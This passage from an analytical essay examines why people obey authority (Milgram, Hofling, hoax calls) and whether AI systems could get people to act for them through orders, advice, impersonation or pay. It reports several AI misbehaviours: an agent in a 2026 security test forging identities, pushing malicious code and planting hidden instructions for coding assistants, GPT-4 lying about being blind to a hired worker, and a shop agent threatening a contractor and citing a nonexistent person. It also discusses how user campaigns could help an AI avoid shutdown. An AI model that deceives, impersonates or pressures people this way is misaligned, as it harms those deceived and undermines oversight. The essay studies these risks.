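| The experimenter left and could only telephone | 9 of 40 | 23% |
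| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| The experimenter put an ordinary man in charge and left | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| An ordinary man suggested the shocks, but nobody had put him in charge | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two experimenters disagreed | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| A partner pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 | 93% |
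| The participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 | 3% |

The last row suggests that the participants didn't want to hurt anyone. When they chose the shock level themselves, 39 out of 40 stayed below the maximum, so the orders must account for most of the shocks in the baseline.

Participants obeyed much less often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in person. Milgram reported that some told the experimenter they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. This let them avoid both hurting the learner and arguing with the experimenter, which is much harder when the experimenter is in the room.

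In the version where 20% went to the end, the ordinary man only made suggestions and the experimenter had left the decision to the participants, yet textbooks often cite this result as evidence that people obey only a legitimate authority. When the experimenter had put such a man in charge, 55% went to the end, which suggests an authority can pass its power on to someone else. But that version had only 20 participants, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

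Accounts differ on how many participants reached 450 volts when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions. Scientific American reports that nobody did. Haslam and colleagues give a figure of four, which they took from the second part of that version because the first part ended at 150 volts. In both accounts, obedience was far below the baseline.

Obedience fell to 10% when two fellow teachers refused, but rose only to 73% when two urged the participant on, an increase that could be due to chance. Obedience also fell when the learner was physically or personally closer to the participant. Sixteen of 40 participants went to the end with the learner in the same room, 12 of 40 when they had to hold his hand to a shock plate, and three of 20 when he was a friend or relative.

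In the 21 versions where the experimenter wanted people to go to 450 volts, 323 of 740 did and 417 stopped sooner. Not all of the 417 defied an order, because some versions let people choose the level.

Even the baseline figure may reflect more pressure than Milgram described. According to *Psych, Lies, and Audiotape* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the man who played the experimenter had to keep to the script only in the first two variations, and he prodded one woman 26 times before she gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. His results therefore show what a determined experimenter can get people to do, and probably overstate how readily people would follow a single instruction.

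### Replications that stopped at 150 volts

Ethics rules now prevent psychologists from repeating Milgram's full procedure. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore ended each session just after the learner first demanded his release. In the version of the experiment he copied, 79% of the participants who continued past this point went on to the end. He also screened out volunteers who might find the experience too upsetting.

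In the basic condition of Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, 70% of 40 people were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. If 79% of those people had gone on to the end, the same share as in Milgram's experiment, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% of Milgram's.

Another 30 people saw someone else refuse first, and 63% of them were still ready to go on. This conflicts with Milgram's 10%, but the experiments differed. Burger used one dissenter, who stopped before the learner had seriously protested, while Milgram used two, who stopped after the learner had begun demanding his release. Participants may have taken a single early refusal for squeamishness but seen two later ones as a sign that something was wrong.

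In Poland, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues ended their version of Milgram's experiment at the tenth of the 30 switches. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017) reports that 90 percent of their 80 participants pressed it. This doesn't necessarily show more obedience than Milgram found, because, as Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* notes, the Polish study used weaker shocks. More participants refused when the learner was a woman, but the researchers caution in a press release from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

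### Were the participants persuaded after all?

Milgram's explanation was that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the results. If he was right, obedience doesn't require persuasion, and a participant could think the shocks were wrong throughout and still press the switches. This fits the distress Milgram saw. It also fits the very high obedience among people who only read out the words, since they could easily tell themselves that their partner was responsible.

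The theory explains less well why people stopped. Milgram could say that a refusing colleague or a nearby victim breaks the agentic state, but that only restates the result unless somebody measures the state separately. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several simpler explanations for obedience, including the awkwardness of openly defying an authority, surprise at an unexpected task, and the tendency to continue what one has begun. None of these requires a participant to approve of the shocks either.

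The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's participants were more willing than he supposed. In their theory of engaged followership, people help an authority because they identify with its project, in this case a scientific study. PsyPost's *Human obedience* (2012) summarizes their view that terrible acts involve enthusiasm as well as obedience. To test the theory, they and a colleague asked psychologists and students to judge how far participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would have identified with the experimenter or the learner, and compared these ratings with the obedience rates. However, nobody had asked the participants themselves how far they identified with either.

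In *Shock treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015), 14 professional actors went through Milgram's procedure in character, without knowing what was going to happen. Nearly all who heard the experimenter's fourth reply to their objections, that they had no choice, refused to continue. Supporters of engaged followership emphasize this result because the fourth reply is the one most like an order, while an earlier one appeals to the needs of the experiment. But people hear the fourth reply only after objecting several times, so it may fail because they are the most determined to stop.

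If Haslam and Reicher are right, the participants did act on an attitude, namely their belief that science is worthwhile. Most of them probably believed this already, so the experimenter got them to act on it with little persuasion. That would be unusual, because people who support a broad cause seldom do something unpleasant for it. Haslam and Reicher's account would also mean that people obey an authority much less when they dislike its aims.

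A third possibility is that many participants didn't think they were hurting anyone. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzes an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. It reports that in 18 of the experiment's 23 versions, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. On the recordings, according to PsyPost, most obedient participants justified continuing by saying they believed the learner was not really in danger. Some of them may have been making excuses.

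Another Scientific American article reports a reanalysis of Milgram's data in which participants "overwhelmingly affirmed" that they had believed in the set-up. The two findings are compatible, because four in five participants leaned toward belief but nearly half had some doubt. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, published in 1974, 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought he probably was.

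Full belief was less common among the obedient (48%) than among those who had stopped (63%). These percentages imply that about 37% of the full believers went to 450 volts. Doubt therefore seems to have raised the obedience rate, but it can't account for all the obedience. In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King left little room for doubt by having students give real shocks to a puppy they could see. Twenty of the 26 students went to the maximum, though they may have cared less about a puppy than they would have about a man.

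A participant who thought that Yale would never let a volunteer come to harm did not have to overcome his conscience. The experimenter's calm and the university's name made this belief seem reasonable, though nobody had argued for it. In such cases, the authority changes someone's beliefs about the facts but not his attitude toward hurting people. If the shocks had been real, he would have helped injure a man without knowing it.

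### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested obedience in working hospitals in 1966. A man the nurses had never met phoned the ward, said he was a doctor and asked the nurse on duty to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the order later. The drug was fake and not on the hospital's approved list. Its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules barred nurses from acting on such an order.

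Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them, and one refused. But when the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would not give the drug. As with LaPiere's hotels, people complied with a real request that others had said they would refuse.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose and assumed that a dose from a doctor must be safe. The others never noticed it. According to the page, neither response clearly supports the agentic state, since nobody asked the nurses whom they held responsible. Much like Milgram's doubters, the nurses who noticed believed that someone in authority would not ask for anything dangerous.

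Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Two of the 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's revision notes, *Hofling et al. (1966)*. JoVE links the lower compliance to the chance to consult others. Because the drug, the doctor and the freedom to consult all changed at once, we can't tell how much each mattered. But a known doctor got much less obedience than an unknown one, so the caller's standing can't have been decisive.

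### The caller who said he was a policeman

For at least ten years starting in 1994, one or more men called restaurants and grocery stores across the United States, mostly in small towns, and claimed to be police officers. The caller typically said an employee had stolen something and told the manager to search her. Managers strip-searched employees on the caller's instructions. Newspapers and police learned of more than 70 such calls in 30 states.

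In the worst known case, at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, the caller kept an assistant manager and then her fiancé following his orders for more than three hours, while his demands grew from a search to sexual assault. He also claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part and the assistant manager phoned the manager, who knew nothing about it. Reports of such calls stopped after police arrested a suspect, but a jury acquitted him.

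The assistant manager seems to have believed that she was helping the police, so she resembles an unwitting helper as much as an obedient one. We can also learn little from the hoaxes about how many people would do as she did, because nobody knows how many managers hung up. Even if only one in 100 obeyed, a caller could have produced 70 incidents by making about 7,000 calls.

### What obedience depended on

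Each of these authorities spoke for a university, a hospital or the police, all institutions that people recognized. The institution did not have to be prestigious. When Milgram repeated his experiment in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no visible connection to Yale, 19 of 40 people obeyed to the end, compared with 26 and 20 of 40 in two Yale versions with much the same script. Nick Haslam and colleagues found that the setting had no reliable effect across all the conditions. The claim to authority did not have to be true either, since both the doctor and the policeman were impostors.

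Hofling's doctor and the hoax caller got people to obey by telephone, although Milgram's results suggest that the authority must be present. Hofling's nurses were used to taking instructions from doctors, and giving a drug was part of their job. The hoax caller stayed on the line, which gave the manager little chance to think or check. Milgram's participants had an unfamiliar and unpleasant task, and they could easily fake it when left alone with the machine. A system that can only talk is in the caller's position, so it would probably do better with routine requests than with ones that horrify people.

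Gradual steps probably helped too, because someone who has just given a 150-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give one of 165. This is an inference, because nobody can compare obedience with and without the steps. Milgram never told people to start near the highest voltage in any of his 23 versions of the experiment. Hofling's nurses complied with a single request, which suggests that gradual steps matter less when the act looks ordinary.

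Obedience was also higher when nobody nearby objected. The main exception was Burger's study, in which a single dissenter made little difference. Besides setting an example by refusing, colleagues may know the correct dose or suggest calling the boss.

None of this obedience lasted long. Hofling's nurses needed only a few minutes to prepare a dose, Milgram's sessions took about an hour, and the Kentucky call went on for more than three. Milgram's participants never had to go home, talk it over with family and come back the next morning to give more shocks. Armies and employers get people to obey for years, but they also pay them, punish them for refusing and surround them with others who obey.

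## Do people obey an AI, or an AI posing as a person?

Many people still obey when a robot replaces the researcher in an obedience experiment. They usually obey a robot less than they would a person, but an AI can avoid this disadvantage by passing for a human. Criminals already use AI to imitate executives and officials, and in July 2026 an AI agent invented several people to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code.

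Suppose an AI wants a woman to attend Saturday's march. It could order her to go without hiding that it is an AI. It could recommend the march when she asks how to spend her weekend. Or it could phone her in the voice of her union's leader. She might see no reason to take orders from an AI, but she could still be fooled by the phone call. Researchers have run experiments on orders and advice, but the evidence on impersonation comes mostly from crime reports.

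### Robots in the researcher's role

In *Placing robots in positions of authority*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested obedience with a dull, harmless task. According to Discover (2014), the researcher in charge, called Jim, was either a 27-year-old man or a 58-centimeter humanoid robot. Jim told participants to rename hundreds of files by changing "jpg" to "png". IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% obeyed the man and 46% obeyed the robot.

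Some people argued with the robot or tried to get out of the task, but then obeyed. Others may have disobeyed because they assumed the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd, which they could hardly assume about a man, or because they thought a human was in charge. The robot's small body and mild voice probably also made people less likely to obey.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with tedious work and found a smaller difference. They also found that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, so the share who obeyed overstates how much work the robot got from them.

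In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a shortened version of Milgram's experiment, in which 20 people took instructions from a professor and 20 from a robot.

| Study | What people had to do | Obeyed the robot | Obeyed the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Tedious work | 63% | 75% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give apparent shocks | Very high | Very high, with no detectable difference |

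The last row is weak evidence that a robot can get as much obedience as a professor. If 18 of the 20 people in each group had obeyed, for example, the true rates could still differ by nearly 20 percentage points. The experiment also stopped early, at the tenth button, according to Science in Poland. More than 80% of the people in Milgram's version were willing to go past that point, so a professor had little room to do better than a robot. Someone renaming files can get fed up at any moment, so a difference between the two supervisors is more likely to show.

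Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, ran several more experiments with tedious tasks. About half the participants kept working for a robot even after they said they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether people thought it acted on its own, and obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority people thought it had. This suggests that an AI might not need an impressive body to be obeyed, though all the machines they compared had some kind of body, unlike a chatbot.

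The robots' authority came mostly from the people who ran the study, since participants had volunteered for it and those people had put the robot in charge. A company that told its warehouse staff to follow an AI's instructions would give the AI authority in much the same way. The experiments don't show whether people would obey an AI that nobody had put in charge. The robots also gave fairly simple instructions, and a language model that can answer each objection might get more people to continue.

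On the ladder of compliance, renaming files for a robot is closest to grade 4, lawful work that people knowingly do for an AI. The shocks are nearer to grade 5, because some participants may have believed they were hurting someone. But a university had approved the procedure, nobody risked prison, and everyone could go home after one session.

### Following a robot in a fire

Obeying a robot could be much more dangerous in an emergency. In a 2016 Georgia Tech study, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed toward an unfamiliar exit, away from the door people had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed its directions, although it had just guided half of them badly on the way to the room.

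The researchers tried several other ways to reduce people's trust in the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, trust fell only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people went where it pointed, in some cases toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The obedience may be less alarming than it looks. Some participants may have guessed that there was no fire, and others may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study. The researchers considered all of these explanations. The study also didn't compare the robot with a human guide under the same conditions, so the result doesn't support the newspaper headline's suggestion that people trust robots more than they trust people.

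Following the robot is grade 2, relying on an AI's advice. It took about a minute, and walking toward one exit was no harder than walking toward the other. In a real fire, the same short walk could have killed someone who did not want to take a risk.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

Most people who consult an AI ask about things like their sleep, their boss or their marriage, and have time to think about the answer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, studied this kind of advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,302 people in the UK and followed them for two to three weeks. Most participants talked to the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Everybody knew they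 were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had no instructions to advise them.

The control group's figure makes the headline figure less impressive. People may have been glad to take up suggestions from chats about hobbies, or they may tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice. The remaining difference of 16 percentage points is hard to interpret because the two groups received different kinds of advice. To measure how much a chatbot changed behavior, researchers would need to know how many people would have done the same thing anyway, since a man whom GPT-4o advised to go to bed earlier may already have been planning to do so.

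Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether people followed only trivial advice. They used an AI to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested actions were. People said they had followed more than 60% of the high-stakes advice, and the researchers found no reliable drop as the stakes rose, though their estimate leaves room for a modest one. Among people who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. These figures fit poorly with the idea that people follow an AI's advice only when it is easy. But nobody observed the actions, and people who had only started on demanding advice could report that they had followed it.

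Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. No other change to its instructions had a reliable effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization for longer, with 992 people who sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them. Daily use alone may therefore increase an AI's influence over someone.

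People don't follow AI advice blindly, however. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

For a misaligned AI, the more important limit is that the advice in the British trial served the people who asked for it. They chose the subject, and a separate AI filtered out harmful answers. Without the filter, only about 1% of participants would have received a potentially harmful answer. The trial therefore shows that people will act on advice that seems to be in their interest. A misaligned AI would have to find suggestions that seemed useful to the user and also served its own aim, such as recommending that an office hand more of its work to AI.

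### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users also campaigned to keep GPT-4o, the model in the British trial. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online, some writing as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Early in 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again with posts and petitions, but OpenAI went ahead in February.

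People in this campaign acted for the sake of a model they knew was an AI. Because many of them acted together, the campaign fits grade 7 of the ladder, but at the least demanding end, since a post or a signature takes a few minutes and carries no danger. Some users seemed to feel the kind of loyalty that grade 6 requires, but the campaign didn't test whether they would have risked their jobs or freedom for the model.

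Users appear to have organized the campaign themselves. They wanted GPT-4o back for their own use, as customers sometimes do when a company discontinues a favorite product, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to subscribers who might leave. The model did not need to persuade anyone to campaign, because it was enough that users had enjoyed talking to it for a year or so.

The first protest still kept GPT-4o running for about six more months. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could gain a lot from such a delay. The second protest failed, which suggests that a small group of attached users can't easily stop a company that is determined to retire a model.

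### Orders from fake executives and officials

An AI that passes for a person can use the authority of whoever it imitates, so it doesn't need people to like AIs or accept orders from them. The hoax caller in Kentucky did much the same by posing as a police officer.

Human criminals do this on a large scale. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded about $3 billion in losses from this crime in 2025, and another $798 million in losses to people who posed as government officials.

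The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) links only a small part of these losses to AI. Victims mentioned AI in 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise. Those 135 complaints involved losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of all losses from business email compromise. For government impersonation, victims mentioned AI in 260 of 32,424 complaints, with losses of $7.1 million. The true figures are probably higher because, as PPC Land points out, the FBI counted a complaint only if the victim referred to AI, and a clerk who pays a false invoice may never learn that an AI wrote the email.

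Even so, the figures suggest that impersonation works well without a cloned voice or faked video. An ordinary email, which any language model can write, is often enough.

A case from Hong Kong shows how a more elaborate disguise can overcome suspicion. Early in 2024, police there reported that an employee of a multinational firm, later identified as the British engineering company Arup, had received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with fakes of the officer and several colleagues that looked and sounded like the real people. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

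That check would have prevented the loss if it had come before the first transfer. A rule that a second person must separately confirm large payments before approving them might also have prevented it. A few months later, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive and asked him which book he had recently recommended. The caller hung up. The Kentucky call ended once the assistant manager phoned the real manager. Each of these checks relied on something the impostor didn't control, such as a known telephone number or a shared memory. Looking more closely at the faces on the screen would have been a weaker defense.

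The people who paid helped unwittingly, which is grade 3 on the ladder. They hadn't changed their opinion of theft; they thought they were doing their jobs or obeying the law.

Their acts were quick, like most of those in the AI experiments, but not always cheap. The Arup employee was spending the firm's money, but victims of gold courier scams often give up their own savings, handing cash or precious metals to a courier because someone posing as an official or a technician told them to. The FBI received about 725 complaints of these scams in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 each. People will evidently hand over very large sums on the orders of a fake authority, at least if they believe they are protecting their money or obeying the law.

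These figures don't show how often such attempts succeed, because most complaints to the FBI come from people who lost something. People who delete the email or hang up seldom report it. In nearly all known cases, humans chose the victims and collected the money, so the cases are better evidence of what a false identity can achieve than of what an AI could achieve alone.

### The programmer and the false accounts

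In July 2026, an AI posed as a person without a criminal directing it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, but nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

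In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can read and propose changes to. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched the maintainers and created false identities to win approval.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas then noticed the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing, and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

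The student didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own conclusion. So he ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

Approving it would have taken almost no effort, and on the ladder it would again have counted as unwitting help. The attack failed because the student could test the code itself, whoever vouched for it. The clerk in Hong Kong had no comparable way to test a payment instruction and could check it only by finding out who had really sent it.

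Consulting other people normally protects us, but the second account posed as one of those people. Hofling's nurses obeyed a stranger on the telephone, while nurses in the later study, who were free to consult colleagues, mostly did not. Online, an AI can pose as both the caller and the colleagues. In Milgram's laboratory, two companions who urged the participant on made little difference, but the student's doubts suggest that false supporters can at least unsettle someone who is right.

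The agent also tried routes that depended less on people. It sent developers messages with harmful files, and it hid instructions where a developer's AI coding assistant might read and follow them. If the hidden instructions had worked, the agent would not have needed human approval, so the developer's attitude and obedience would not have mattered.

One failed attempt can't show how often such pressure would succeed. AISI had also created unusual conditions, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't complete the task within the rules. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But it judges that several attempts came close to succeeding, because people's vigilance stopped the agents and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

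## Can an AI pay people instead of persuading them?

An AI with money can get people to do ordinary tasks without persuading them of anything. AI agents have hired shop staff and advertised errands, although in the best-documented trials people supplied the money and the legal cover. Criminals and intelligence services have also paid strangers to break the law, sometimes for only a few thousand dollars. But some people refuse such offers or report them, and paying people is a poor way to win lasting loyalty or the help of millions.

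### What the pay has to cover

Suppose the organizers of the march against the mines need someone to carry a banner for four hours. The woman who supports the ban might do it for nothing. Her neighbor, who has no view on coal, might want $60, and a miner might want $500 or refuse at any price. Economists call the lowest pay a person will accept for a job their reservation wage.

Pay can make up for a weak attitude, so the neighbor can carry the banner without changing their opinion of coal. Some workers don't need to know the aim, like the driver who delivers the banner without seeing what it says. This helps explain why, in the review by Albarracín and colleagues, incentives changed behavior more than most kinds of message did.

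People usually want more for work they find distasteful. A simple model from Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, amounts to saying that a person accepts a job if:

w – c – am ≥ u

A person will take the job only if the wage, w, is at least their reservation wage, u + c + am. Here u is the value of whatever they would do instead, c is the cost of the effort, a is how much they mind doing immoral things, and m is how immoral the job seems.

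If the neighbor values her afternoon at $50 and the effort at $10, she will carry a harmless banner for $60. If the banner falsely accuses a mine manager of a crime, and she wants another $40 for her part in that, her price rises to $100. But if nobody tells her the accusation is false, her price stays at $60. A payer who hides the purpose of a harmful job can therefore get it done more cheaply.

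### The extra pay for immoral work

Schneider and colleagues measured this extra pay in two experiments in Zurich. In one, 240 participants competed for jobs in groups of six over 15 rounds, each naming the lowest wages they would accept. The job was to recommend one of ten options to a client. Workers in some groups gave an honest recommendation, while those in others had to recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. Everyone in a group could see photographs of the members who had taken the work.

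The wage for honest advice settled near 2.90 Swiss francs (about $2.90). Dishonest advice paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the difference didn't shrink as the rounds went on.

Some people wouldn't give dishonest advice for any wage on offer. An earlier game had tested whether participants would lie for money at a charity's expense. Of those who had not lied, 21.5% never offered to give dishonest advice, even though they could have asked for 50 francs, compared with 4.3% of those who had lied.

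The second experiment, with 354 participants, tested whether people refused immoral work simply to prevent harm. Computerized workers filled any job that people turned down, so refusing did not prevent the harm. The immoral job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants considered unethical. It still paid about half a franc more than neutral work, which paid little more than half a franc by the end.

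People therefore seem to want extra pay for being personally involved, even when someone else would do the job anyway.

The stakes were small, and most people who do harmful work face different pressures from students in a laboratory. In Swiss wage data, industries that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, after Schneider and colleagues accounted for many differences between workers and industries. Other unpleasant features of those jobs could explain part of the gap. The jobs were also legal, so the figures don't include the extra pay people would want for risking prison.

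### The worker GPT-4 hired

The best-known case of an AI paying a person comes from tests of OpenAI's model GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Vice reported that the model had "actively deceived" a real person to get what it wanted. The log that the evaluators later published, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much of the plan came from people. (ARC Evals is now METR.)

The researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They gave it a false name, an account on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and a debit card with $250. The model could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out its commands and described each page to it.

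The model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who soon opened the account. But when the model tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA and proposed passing the problem to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then went back to the worker, who solved one and asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot.

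Nobody had scripted an answer. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved a second puzzle, and the model gave him five stars and a 10% tip. By then the puzzle had probably expired, and the researcher ended the test.

The model came up with the deception, but it had not chosen the aim, earned the money or found the way past its main obstacle by itself. The worker's behavior has held up better as evidence. He did the work before he had any idea who the client was, and when he became suspicious, a single sentence reassured him.

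### A marketplace short of jobs

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people, give them tasks and pay them. Early offers included $100 for holding up a sign saying an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites a company figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. The site's home page advertises its number of profiles but gives no count of completed jobs.

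The available records suggest that few people got work at first. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on February 20, which had attracted 50,953 applications. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no workers. A client can close a listing without hiring anyone, so "completed" may not mean that the work was done. One of the researchers applied for a trivial task, did it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing.

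*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited three sites in May and found a larger market, though clients had already cancelled 531 of the 981 listings collected. All but one of the 981 came from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks left 779 listings. The sites attributed only 72 of these to an agent or bot, under 20 names.

These labels are unreliable. In February, about a third of the listings had come through channels meant for software, yet the site labeled the client "human" on every one of them. Because people can use those channels too, nobody knows how many of the clients were AI agents acting alone. Applicants couldn't tell either, so someone who took such a job might have worked for an AI without knowing it.

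RentAHuman is therefore weak evidence that AI agents already hire much human labor. It is better evidence that people are willing to do such work. The site drew far more applicants than jobs, so an AI with money to spend would have had plenty of candidates.

### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. Its work with Anthropic began in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the model Claude chose the stock, set prices and could pay Andon Labs staff to do physical jobs. The shop lost money. At one point Claude cited a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and when a real employee objected, it threatened to find another contractor to restock the shelves. Later, after a report of shoplifting, it offered an Anthropic employee work as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. PYMNTS's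 *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports Anthropic's finding that its shop agents still needed substantial human support after improvements.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made scheduling mistakes and ordered far too much of some goods. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while struggling with a website's list of countries.

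The workers didn't depend on Luna for their wages, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). People were also involved in the shop's first dismissal. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. It left human staff to review and carry out the decision.

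The staff don't seem to have needed much respect for their manager. One told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI*, that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". At a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. The baristas kept making coffee but laughed at the manager and displayed its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

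These workers are at grade 4 on the ladder of compliance, which covers lawful paid work knowingly done for an AI. The trials show that people will accept such work, at least when a company run by people guarantees their wages, but not that anyone would rely on an AI alone to pay them.

### Strangers who broke the law for money

The evidence that people will do illegal work for pay comes from cases where humans hired them. But in many of these cases, the people hiring recruited online and never met the people they paid, so an AI could in principle have sent the same messages.

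In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and equipment for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Their organizer, Dylan Earl, was a British man of about 20 who had made contact online with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. According to evidence at the trial, his contact then complained that he had acted without approval and said it was impossible to pay for the fire. A court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison. The jury acquitted one man who was accused of driving the others there and had denied knowing about the plan.

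Two months later, an arsonist set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said the young Ukrainians involved had been willing to do it for a promised €10,000 and a used BMW. A court later sentenced one of them, who was 17 at the time of the fire, to more than three years in prison. In December 2023, a Polish court convicted 14 people of working for a Russian spy ring that had planned to derail trains carrying aid to Ukraine. Their sentences ranged from 13 months to six years.

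North Korea also pays people in the United States to help its IT workers pass as local. The workers get remote jobs at American companies under false names, and the companies unknowingly help fund the scheme by paying their salaries. Christina Chapman kept company laptops for such workers at her home in Arizona. US prosecutors said the scheme had brought in more than $17 million from over 300 companies, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Three other Americans, who pleaded guilty that November to lending their identities and hosting laptops, had earned at least $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397.

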